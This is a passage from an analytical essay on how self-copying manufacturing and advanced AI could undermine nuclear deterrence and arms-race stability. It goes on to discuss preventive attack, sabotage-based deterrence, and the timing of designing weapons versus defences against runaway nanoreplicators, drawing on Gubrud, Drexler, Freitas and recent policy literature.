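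But interceptors that share sensors and software tend to miss for the same reasons. If there is a 5 percent chance that a new kind of decoy fools the whole system, building a thousand interceptors per warhead leaves that chance at 5 percent. A rival can also stage misleading missile tests so that the defender trains its AI on false data. Gubrud noted that a warhead can also be set to explode when an interceptor reaches it, opening a gap in the defences for the warheads behind it.

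Aschenbrenner's example of effective defence is Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 weapons. Many were slow drones, and Israel is a small country that had a lot of help. Even at 99 percent, three weapons out of 300 get through. Israel could bear that because the weapons carried ordinary explosives.

A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's territory ahead of time, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

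### Shelters

Every method so far is meant to reduce the number of warheads that arrive. Gubrud also considered reducing the deaths each one would cause. Machines built by assemblers could dig deep tunnels with sealed air and water supplies for the whole population, and transport systems could evacuate the cities in perhaps a few hours. He thought construction might take only days once replicators were working.

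Shelters are modest technology, but they could weaken deterrence by changing what losses a leader will accept. A leader who would never sacrifice two million lives for victory might accept losing two city centres if they were empty. One or two retaliatory warheads would then destroy buildings and industry but kill few people, and an attacker with nanofactories might rebuild quickly.

However, the preparations would be very hard to hide. A rival that saw a hostile power moving its people underground would have good reason to expect an attack, and could put its own forces on alert before the evacuation was complete. It could also build weapons designed to spread more radioactivity, which would leave survivors little habitable land to return to.

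### How a threatened state could respond

The most direct response is a larger arsenal. By Gubrud's count, the world had made about 125,000 nuclear weapons by 1997. He thought that a country such as China or India could build tens of thousands within a decade or so using ordinary technology, and that a nanotechnic power could build millions. If a country had a million warheads, and an attack destroyed 99.9 percent of them and defences stopped 99.9 percent of the rest, one would still get through.

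A countermeasure that takes a decade is too slow if the attacker needs only months, so a state that expected to fall behind would have to start early. Hiding weapons better is quicker, and so is adopting launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the attacking warheads land. Even if the attacker destroys 95 percent of the silos, the missiles may already have been launched. The policy doesn't help against sabotage that gives no warning or a cyberattack that blinds the sensors, and it creates a risk of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

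A nuclear state could also use its weapons against the new machines. Gubrud expected nanosystems, especially early ones, to be very sensitive to radiation. Hardening them would reduce their performance and probably not protect them from the most radioactive weapons.

States can take many of these measures without matching the leader's technology, but the measures take time. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends largely on whether the leader's advantage grows faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would be able to see a network of ocean sensors or interceptors being built, but they might not notice better analysis of existing satellite images, and so could become vulnerable without knowing that they needed to respond.

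Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could upset mutual deterrence, and notes that a successful disarming strike could begin and end a great-power war within hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold if AI improves gradually, but agree that very sudden progress could change that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how suddenly AI will improve.

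### An attack nobody can rehearse

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system was right and had identified every decoy, then order an attack with hundreds or thousands of weapons based on that belief.

It would be reasonable to doubt the plan even if each part looked excellent. Suppose an attacker has to find submarines, find trucks, destroy silos, disable communications and intercept any surviving weapons. If each of these five parts has a 95 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 77 percent chance. To raise that to 99 percent, each part needs a 99.8 percent chance. Showing by experiment that a part fails no more than once in 500 attempts takes about 1,500 successful trials in a row. The attacker cannot run even one full trial against the real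 target, because the rival might mistake it for the start of a war.

Simulation helps an attacker only to the extent that it knows what it is simulating, and nuclear states keep the relevant details secret. AI might eventually infer many of those secrets, as Pruet and colleagues suggest, but the attacker would still have to decide how far to trust the inferences. This doubt makes a disarming attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, because leaders sometimes gamble on bad odds, particularly if they think war is coming anyway.

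### What would defeat a state without nuclear weapons

Against a country with no nuclear weapons, an attack can be far from perfect and still win:

| What the attacker achieves | Rival without nuclear weapons | Rival with 300 nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 95 percent of the rival's missiles | The rival can do little more damage at long range | About 15 warheads survive |
| Intercepts 90 percent of what the rival fires | A few buildings are hit | One warhead in ten reaches its target |
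| Shuts down the rival's command network for a day | Its forces fight without coordination and may collapse | Submarine crews may still have orders to retaliate |
| Has twenty times as many drones | The attacker probably wins the war | The attacker wins battles but can still lose its cities |

Self-copying factories or much better AI could plausibly produce everything in the middle column. The attacker could lose some battles, then find and fix faults in its weapons during the war. But an attack on a nuclear state has to succeed against every hidden weapon on the first attempt, and the technologies it needs to detect submarines and intercept missiles are among those least likely to work when first used.

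A breakthrough could therefore put most countries at the leading state's mercy years before it threatened Russia or China. Gubrud concluded that a state falling behind in the technology race would want to keep its nuclear weapons and perhaps build more, and that a state without any might want to acquire them.

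## How unbuilt arsenals affect stability between states

A new arsenal can cause a war before anyone has built it, because governments act on what they expect their rivals to have. Cold War strategists judged military rivalries by two kinds of stability. Arms-race stability means neither side gains much by building up first or faster, and crisis stability means neither side gains much by attacking first. Two countries with several hundred well-hidden nuclear missiles each are fairly stable in both ways, because another hundred missiles would change little and a surprise attack would bring retaliation.

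In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud argued that self-copying production would undermine both arms-race stability and crisis stability between rivals. He focused mainly on countries of roughly equal strength, rather than a runaway leader like the one in Drexler's argument. He thought two such countries could go to war even if they began with no quarrel, because each had armed forces within reach of the other.

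### Why neither side could afford to build up second

His argument about arms races has four steps:

1. A stock of self-copying machinery doubles at regular intervals.
2. A state that starts one doubling late therefore has half as much as its rival until materials or energy run short.
3. An advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.
4. Each state must therefore start building as soon as it suspects that the other has, and would do better to start first.

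In an ordinary arms race, a government has more time to confirm what a rival is building. If the rival starts building 50 extra tanks a month, a government that takes a week to confirm this falls about a dozen tanks behind. If the rival's machinery doubles every day, the same delay puts the government at a 128-to-1 disadvantage, so it would have to react to rumours. But if the machinery doubles once a year, a week's delay puts the government only about 1 percent behind, and it has plenty of time to check. Gubrud's argument is therefore strong for nanofactories but fairly weak for the automated industry that Binder describes, at least in its early years.

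Exact equality is also unlikely, as Gubrud pointed out, because one side's machines would copy themselves faster or its territory would hold more resources. The weaker side might start building early and in secret, then feel compelled to use its temporary lead before losing it. An established power that saw a smaller rival catching up might attack to avoid being overtaken.

Gubrud doubted that states would leave so much cheap capacity to build weapons idle for long. They might add weapons cautiously at first, but their rivals would notice and respond. Nuclear history gives some reason to question this, since by his own account the United States and the Soviet Union could probably have built several times as many warheads as they did, but had no reason to. However, extra warheads would have given them little advantage, whereas extra drones or interceptors might win a war.

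His remedy was for governments to promise not to mass-produce weapons or prepare the factories for it. He wrote that governments can verify this promise by letting treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory, whereas a ban on using assemblers to make weapons is easy to dismiss as unverifiable.

How well inspections work again depends on the doubling time. Suppose a treaty allows each country 1,000 tonnes of self-copying machinery for civilian use, and inspectors visit once a month. With yearly doubling, a country that cheated could add about 6 percent between visits. With daily doubling, it could reach 10 million tonnes in less than two weeks. Monitoring would then have to be continuous, and it would probably have to cover raw materials and electricity as well as the machines. A country would struggle to hide the material and power used by the last of those doublings, but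 it could more easily expel the monitors. Gubrud expected a weak treaty to collapse this way in a serious crisis.

### Crowded seas and orbits

Missile submarines helped keep the Cold War stable because they could hide. Surface ships made it less stable because they were easy to find and often close to the enemy, and many people thought a nuclear war might start with a fight between them. Gubrud expected nanotechnology to leave almost everything at sea as exposed as surface ships had been. Nobody owns the oceans or near-Earth orbit, so rivals would fill both with small armed machines, each side's mixed in with the other's.

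As the number of machines rises, each one's nearest enemy gets closer. In open water or space, a thousand times as many machines means roughly a tenth of the distance between them. If enemy weapons travel one kilometre a second, a machine has ten seconds to react to an enemy 10 kilometres away, but only one second at one kilometre. An attacker can also send coded orders in advance for all its machines to fire at the same instant. If they fire lasers, the beams arrive as soon as any warning between the victim's machines could, because no warning can travel faster than light.

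Suppose two equal forces face each other in this way, and one destroys 90 percent of the other in the first instant. It then has ten times as many machines as its enemy and, by Lanchester's law, can destroy the rest while losing about half a percent of its own. If it had waited and the other side had fired first, it would have lost everything. Commanders on both sides would know this, so crisis stability would be close to the worst possible. Land borders would be somewhat safer, because adding weapons does not shorten the distance to an enemy's interior.

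The political scientist James Fearon raises an objection in his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects advanced AI to make it easier to break into military computers. Commanders then couldn't be sure that a complicated operation would work, and Fearon thinks this could be a mild force for peace if both sides had the problem. Ordering a million machines to fire at once would be such an operation. But a defender would have the same doubts about its own machines, and might use them before the enemy could disable them.

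The obvious remedy is to keep opposing forces apart. Gubrud thought the most important step, other than nuclear disarmament, was a treaty banning weapons in orbit and the targeting of satellites from the ground. He also wanted governments to settle who may use the resources of the sea and space before new technology made them worth fighting over. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann also recommended banning space weapons, as well as banning most very small robots and limiting armed vehicles that operate without human control.

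These proposals cover physical objects, which other countries have some chance of finding. A large weapon in orbit is fairly easy to track, but a robot the size of an insect is not, so Altmann's ban on small robots would depend heavily on inspecting the places that make them.

### Arsenals that exist only as designs

Gubrud warned that untested, secret and even "virtual" arsenals would undermine countries' confidence that they could retaliate or resist an attack. A virtual arsenal consists of weapon designs and the capacity to produce them quickly. The state in Drexler's argument would have one as soon as its first assembler worked.

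A virtual arsenal is very hard to count. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Satellites then photographed the launch sites, and in September 1961 a new estimate lowered the number of launchers to between 10 and 25. By then the "missile gap" had worried Americans for about four years. A mistaken estimate of a virtual arsenal could last much longer, because satellites could photograph only ordinary factories.

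Exponential growth magnifies errors in estimating a rival's strength. Suppose analysts know that a rival's machinery doubles every one or two days but can't tell which. After 20 days, the rival could have a thousand times as much machinery as it started with, or a million times. A cautious planner will prepare for the higher figure. The rival can't easily calm these fears, because an empty warehouse doesn't show that it couldn't build weapons quickly, and opening its design files would reveal its best weapons. Its own leaders may not know how many of the designs would work.

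Nuclear latency causes a milder form of the same problem, and Iran is a well-documented case. In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had just over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked anyway in June, and the United States joined it nine days later. Afterwards the inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was, so the attacks made Iran's remaining capacity harder to judge.

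Israel had other reasons for attacking, including Iran's missiles and declared hostility. The alarm a latent arsenal causes depends on what other governments think its owner wants, as well as on its size. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, but no state has attacked its nuclear plants.

Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, but a nanofactory would make weapons from the same feedstock as furniture. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, say that a technology falls into a "dead zone" for arms control when its civilian and military uses look alike and are tightly connected. Inspectors who saw enough to catch cheating would also see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this zone, and a general-purpose nanofactory would probably belong there too.

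Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI systems recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. The equivalent for nanotechnology might be a civilian factory that physically can't make explosives or guidance systems. Its owner could still use it to build a factory without those limits, unless the designers had also prevented that.

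Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspecting AI. They argue that inspections have worked in the past when a military technology looked different from its civilian counterpart and was not integrated into the economy, and that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. This is plausible as long as such a project needs enormous data centres. Their argument doesn't help much with a nanofactory, whose purpose depends on which file its operator loads.

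### Preventive attack

A state that expects to fall behind may attack before its rival's new weapons exist. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined this danger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. In a later version, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, they list four things a government would weigh: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

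Some invented numbers illustrate how these chances combine. Suppose a leader thinks nuclear war and domination by the rival are equally bad. An attack then looks worthwhile only if its risk of starting a nuclear war is lower than the product of the other three chances in the table.

| | Doubtful leader | Convinced leader | Convinced leader, scattered targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage | 50 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
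| Chance that the rival would use it to dominate | 50 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Chance that an attack would prevent this | 40 percent | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Highest risk of nuclear war worth running | 10 percent | 32 percent | 8 percent |

The convinced leader would accept more than three times the risk that the doubtful leader would, even though both face the same rival and have the same weapons. Scattering the targets offsets this, because an attack that probably won't work is hardly worth any risk. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity for this purpose.

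*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes nearly the opposite. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, others would disable its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers already deter each other this way. Attacks on data centres are possible, as Iran showed when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though as part of a wider war.

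According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it. Hardening and scattering data centres would make sabotage more difficult, so a government has to choose between protecting its AI industry from attack and leaving it vulnerable to reassure its rivals. With molecular manufacturing, seeing a rival's project would be harder than sabotaging it. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, but a few people in an ordinary laboratory might build the first assembler.

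Critics at the research organisation RAND think that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development is itself dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called such a threat "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. The reply is reasonable if everyone agrees on which projects are bids for dominance, but agreement may be hard to reach because the same data centre can design both medicines and weapons, and its owner will probably claim that it designs only medicines.

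MAIM also depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously enough to prepare for sabotage. AI Frontiers predicts that they will, because intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on rival AI projects or prepare cyberattacks, and Chinese analysts are probably as aware of the stakes as American ones. This is a good argument that governments will prepare, but a less convincing one that their preparations will deter anyone, because a threat that only the secret services know about can't deter a president or a company from starting a project.

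*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats to attack. A government can start making its own systems resilient without waiting for its rivals to agree.

### Whether racing invites an attack

According to Katzke and Futerman, the argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they point out, a rival should see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The rival would probably not launch an all-out nuclear attack, but might hope to contain a limited war fought with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons.

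They see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that uses so much power, equipment and labour. Or rivals might think they could win, which would require a close race with no time to spare for safety. Espionage adds a further difficulty, because rivals who can steal the project's results will keep up, and those who can't will have a stronger reason to attack.

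Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI in which losing players regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players don't face the consequences of a real war. Their argument is strong against anyone who holds both of its assumptions, but much weaker if rivals think that AI will bring only a moderate military advantage, or that they could copy it within a year.

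Burdette and Demelash looked at three ways a preventive war might begin and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This makes sense because a government with a monopoly has evidence that the technology works and may have new weapons to attack with, whereas a government that is behind would have to start a war based on a forecast, against an opponent that is still strong.

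A trailing country might also be content to let someone else go first. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the 2025 collection that China might let American companies reach AGI and then copy their work, expecting to put AGI to better use. A preventive attack by China would then destroy the research it hoped to steal.

### How a false belief can cause a war

A leader deciding whether to attack can only use the chances as they appear at the time. The leader in the table's second column would therefore make the same calculation even if the rival would never have gained a decisive advantage. So Fearon could be right that AI will not make a disarming nuclear strike possible, and Mueller could also be right that fear of such a strike might start a war.

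The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed, or said they believed, that it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein could have done more to prove that he had disarmed, but he had reasons to keep Iran uncertain. A government with a library of weapon designs could similarly want some rivals to fear it and others to feel safe.

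Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, when desperation about its declining position helped produce a disastrous attack on a stronger country. He does not think such cases are typical. Wars between states are rare, deterrence usually works, and leaders tend to avoid large risks when they can see them. He worries more about small attacks that a government hopes to keep secret, such as sabotage or assassination, because threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker that doesn't expect to be identified.

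In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Brundage argues that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. For designs held in reserve, Kreps has a point about the length of the wait, since every year gives each side more time to imagine what the other has designed. But a race also gives both sides reasons to keep their work secret, so it would shorten the period of uncertainty without removing it.

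Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that the American government has little control over such claims, because companies attract investment by promising enormous changes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for making the AI industry resilient, so that a government has less to fear from an attack and rivals would gain less by launching one.

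### The case for being first

Many people have concluded the opposite, that the safest course is to stay ahead. *Joint Vision 2010*, a 1996 Pentagon pamphlet that Gubrud criticised, promised "full spectrum dominance" through better technology. Drexler thought the United States and its allies had to pursue the research vigorously. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the American government's 2025 AI plan called it "imperative" to win the race.

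The best argument for continuing work on assemblers is that restraint protects nobody if the other side cheats. A country that stopped and later discovered a secret foreign programme might have only days to respond and no machines of its own to respond with.

Whether racing is wise then depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give one set of values to represent the case for racing, which they reject, and Katzke and Futerman give another. Higher numbers are better for the government making the choice:

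| Outcome | Case for racing | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 10 |
| Only this government races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, a government should race only if it expects its rival to. By their numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be better than even. Inspections therefore don't have to provide certainty, but they have to provide much more confidence if governments expect to gain a great deal from winning.

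Katzke and Futerman give winning alone such a low value because the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI, or see a few people use the AI to take over the country. That seems right if all of these are likely. A government that trusts its engineers and its constitution will value winning alone more highly, and inspections will then have to be better.

Gubrud proposed an integrated international security system, which he described as in effect a single global regime, with countries keeping their own local laws. He thought nothing less would last once several rivals had assemblers. He also called for nuclear disarmament, although he had argued that nuclear weapons might restrain a country with a lead in nanotechnology. Giving them up before the new system was working would remove one of the few protections for a country that had fallen behind.

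His more modest proposals would still allow a race to develop the technology, because they limit weapons and mass production but not research. A government could accept foreign monitors in its factories while trying to build the first assembler, but its rivals would have to believe that it would let the monitors stay after it succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a government cannot make such a promise credible.

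## How designing ahead changes estimates of catastrophe

Designs held in reserve could cause a war through fear alone. They would also change how dangerous the years after a breakthrough are for everyone. Engineers can design defences ahead of time as well as weapons, so whether designing ahead raises or lowers the risk depends mainly on whether the weapons or the defences are ready first.

### The window of exposure

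The window of exposure is the time during which someone can build a weapon but no working defence against it exists. If the chance of disaster is the same in every year of the window, the total risk is

risk = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^(years in the window)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent in each year that the weapon exists without a defence. If nobody has designed anything in advance, the weapon takes three years after the breakthrough and the defence takes five, so there are two years without a defence and the risk is about 4 percent. The table compares this with cases where engineers do some of the work beforehand.

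| Designed ahead | Weapon ready after | Defence ready after | Window | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years | 4 percent |
| Weapon only | At once | 5 years | 5 years | 9.6 percent |
| Weapon and defence | At once | 1 year | 1 year | 2 percent |
| Defence only | 3 years | 1 year | None | None |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Each year of work saved on the weapon adds a year to the window, and each year saved on the defence removes one.

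The seemingly ideal case in the last row would be hard to achieve, because engineers designing a defence have to imagine the weapon in some detail, which means doing part of the weapon's design. The table also assumes that every design works. If a weapon failed on first use, the defenders would have more time. A hidden fault in a defence would leave them vulnerable without anyone knowing.

### When more people have the designs

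The yearly chance of catastrophe is likely to grow as more people gain the means to build the weapon, so a fixed chance is probably too simple. Suppose instead that each person with the means has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, by attack or accident, independently of the others. Five such people over one year then pose the same risk as one over five years.

| Window | One holder | One holder at first, doubling every year | Ten holders |
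|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 percent | 2 percent | 18 percent |
| 2 years | 4 percent | 5.9 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 years | 9.6 percent | 47 percent | 64 percent |

If the number of holders keeps growing, a long window is far more dangerous than a short one. That growth strengthens the case for starting on defences early, but it weakens the case for designing both weapons and defences ahead, because the weapon files might sit on computers for years before the breakthrough and someone might copy them. If three groups had the design on the first day of the window, a one-year window would carry a risk of 5.9 percent, higher than the 4 percent from designing nothing ahead.

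A stolen design is useless without a machine to build it, so theft might add little risk while only one government had a nanofactory. The risk would grow if nanofactories spread. In a review of atomically precise manufacturing, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, raised the possibility that an individual or small group could use nanofactories to mass-produce weapons cheaply. How dangerous a group was might then depend mainly on whether it had access to good designs.

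Holders would not really act independently either. Several might deter one another, or one attack might draw in the rest.

### Why Drexler expected attack to come first

Drexler thought a dangerous replicator would be simpler than a system able to stop it. There is some support for this in nature, where a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The attacker needs only one design that works, while the defender has to recognise and stop new ones. The argument is less convincing for weapons that don't copy themselves, since a concrete bunker, for instance, is much simpler than a bomb that can destroy it.

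If Drexler was right, equal effort would finish the weapon before the defence. But with design-ahead, both designs could be ready in time if the breakthrough is far enough away. Suppose a weapon takes three years to design and a defence takes ten. With twenty years' notice, engineers could finish both designs, and the defence's greater complexity would affect only how long it took to build and install.

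Forty years have passed since *Engines of Creation*, but there is little sign that anyone has used that time to design defences. When Open Philanthropy looked into the subject, Drexler told its staff that he knew of no technical research agenda for reducing the risks, though such agendas already existed for AI.

### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

One of Drexler's safeguards was a sealed assembler laboratory, where researchers could build and test anything but only information could leave. This is more practical than it sounds because the machines would be very small. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents and Abuse*, another chapter of the 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, points out that a few cubic microns would be a large workspace for them, and that a spark of static electricity could incinerate a device that size. A wall one centimetre thick would be 10,000 times as wide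 as a one-micron machine, equivalent to 20 kilometres of wall for a two-metre person.

Such a laboratory should protect well against accidents, and it would let engineers try out a small defence against a live replicator. But a government could also test weapons there. Even with the machines sealed inside, it could take the tested design out as a file, and anyone with an assembler could then build the weapon elsewhere.

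Drexler also proposed limited assemblers, which can make only certain things or work only in certain conditions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends a "broadcast architecture", in which assemblers act on instructions sent from outside and so are very unlikely to copy themselves where those instructions don't reach. They would also run on simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, not on the complex molecules in living things. These limits would make an escape much less dangerous, and restricting what assemblers can make would hinder ordinary criminals, but a state that builds its own assemblers could leave the limits out.

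Robert Freitas, who co-wrote that book, had earlier proposed a stricter rule. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (Freitas, 2000) called for an immediate international moratorium on building autonomous replicators that forage for their own materials. It exempted software simulations, which Freitas considered essential preparation, so people could still design such a replicator in full. That would help defenders study the threat, but it would also allow the most dangerous case in the first table, in which the weapon is ready at the breakthrough and the defence is not.

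### Active shields

Drexler's most ambitious safeguard was the active shield, a system of defensive machines that people would spread through the environment in advance to find and destroy dangerous replicators.

Freitas calculated that examining every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take about 10²¹ defensive robots, each about a micron across. Together they would fill only a cube ten metres on each side and use about 10 gigawatts of power, so materials and energy would not be much of an obstacle.

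He also thought defenders would have several advantages over replicators that were still multiplying. They could build their machines beforehand, they would not have to copy themselves or hide during the fight, and it usually takes less effort to wreck a complex machine than to make one. He gave a condition for holding the replicators' numbers steady:

mass of defenders ≥ mass of replicators × (time to disable one ÷ time for one to copy itself)

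If a defender needs 10 seconds to find and disable a replicator that copies itself in 100 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold back ten tonnes of replicators. If the defender needs 1,000 seconds, the same tonne can hold back only a tenth of a tonne. Freitas expected this time to be short, but nobody has measured it.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), a message to a mailing list, the computer scientist Hal Finney objected that the shield would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the replicators it had to fight in Freitas's main example used energy less efficiently than green plants. By the time anyone could build the shield, he wrote, gray goo could have wiped out the world "ten times over". This is a strong objection to relying on a shield, and it supports Drexler's own view that attack would come first, but it doesn't show that a shield could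 never work.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that blocking research would make this problem worse, because it would slow work on defences more than secret work on weapons. This argument is plausible for a ban on all research, but less so for a narrow rule against building foraging replicators.

Other governments might also object to the shield. A country that could put robots inside every cell on Earth would have a weapon as well as a defence, and its rivals would have to trust it never to change the robots' instructions.

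### How much warning waste heat would give

In his main calculation, Freitas estimated how long runaway replicators would take to turn living things into copies of themselves. He did not expect such machines to appear by accident, because they would be very hard to design.

Robert Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible self-replicating machine that feeds on living things would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. With nothing to slow them, the descendants of a single machine could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours. Machines released in one place and carried by the wind would take about a month to spread around the world. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

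Heat is harder to avoid. The replicators would give off heat as they worked, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so faster consumption would mean a hotter planet. Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the final doubling, in which the replicators consume the second half of all living matter:

shortest final doubling = heat released ÷ (rate at which the Earth radiates heat − rate at which sunlight supplies it)

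The amount of heat depends on how efficient the replicators are. His figures, converted to everyday units, are:

| Warming of the Earth's surface | 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram | 10 megajoules per kilogram | 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19 degrees | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| To the boiling point of water | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

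Freitas considered 100 megajoules per kilogram the most likely figure for such machines. At that efficiency, replicators that warmed the planet by only 4 degrees would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which he thought left plenty of time to respond. Faster replicators would be hotter and so easier to detect.

Finney called the 20-month case absurd because the replicators would need to stay that cool only to consume the whole biosphere unnoticed, and people would notice cities disappearing. He thought a more realistic attacker would accept more warming and design for efficiency. Freitas had estimated that the heat-limited part of an attack that warmed the planet by 19 degrees would take about seven months. Finney pointed out that it would take about three weeks at 10 megajoules per kilogram.

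In a later message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney calculated that efficient replicators could go from a barely noticeable 4-degree warming to boiling in six or seven doublings, within minutes. This leaves out the time needed to heat all of the air that much, which would be about two weeks by Freitas's figure for the atmosphere's heat capacity, although living things in contact with the replicators would cook much sooner. The same lag would delay an alarm based on the planet's average temperature, so Freitas's recommendation of infrared satellites that look for local hot spots is more sensible.

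Peter McCluskey also objected that Freitas calculated the heat from converting all living matter, when an attacker only has to kill it. In *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000), he suggested that a replicator could turn a tenth of what it ate into copies and store the rest, which might let the destruction spread about ten times faster than the heat limit implies. He also mentioned AIDS, wildfires and invasions as cases where early detection had not prevented serious harm.

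Some replicators would give very little warning even by Freitas's figures. He considered solar-powered airborne machines that make copies of themselves from carbon dioxide and other gases. In less than two days, they would block 1 percent of sunlight, enough for existing instruments to detect. Three and a half hours later, they would block nearly all of it. As a defence, he proposed a worldwide net of very fine fibres, which about 88,000 tonnes of robots would carry down through the atmosphere in a day. The robots would have to be ready beforehand, since nobody could design and build them in three and a half hours. More sensitive dust monitors could give earlier warning.

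Heat would be even less useful for revealing a government's new arsenal. In Freitas's seven-month example, the replicators reach 50 million tonnes before global warming begins to slow them, five times the 10-million-tonne force in earlier sections. Satellites might detect a large, hot factory site, but not what it was making.

Freitas recognised that a deliberate attacker would probably not try to consume everything. It could let its machines multiply quietly, then stop the copying and use them all to destroy. Once that happened, he wrote, preparation would be the defenders' only advantage that was still fully effective. The order in which people design weapons and defences therefore matters more than any limit set by heat.

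### A pause between design and release

Drexler also wanted whichever group first developed assemblers to keep the dangerous ones in sealed laboratories and delay wider release until defences were ready.

In the simple model, a pause can protect people for as long as the group's lead lasts. If the weapon is ready at the breakthrough, the defence takes five years, and the nearest rival is two years behind, a pause shortens the window from five years to three and lowers the risk from 9.6 percent to 5.9 percent. To close the window, the leader would need a five-year lead, equal to the longest in Bostrom's table of past weapons races. The leader would also have to keep the designs secret and refrain from using the weapon, which would be hard for a government that believes it is in a race.

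A software case from 2026 shows how such a pause can work. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they named no algorithms and will not publish their methods.

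The defence was already available in newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. These use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The main remaining job is to install them, and both companies brought their planned switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This resembles the case in the first table where engineers have designed both the weapon and the defence, although much of the internet may take longer to switch than two of the richest technology companies. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

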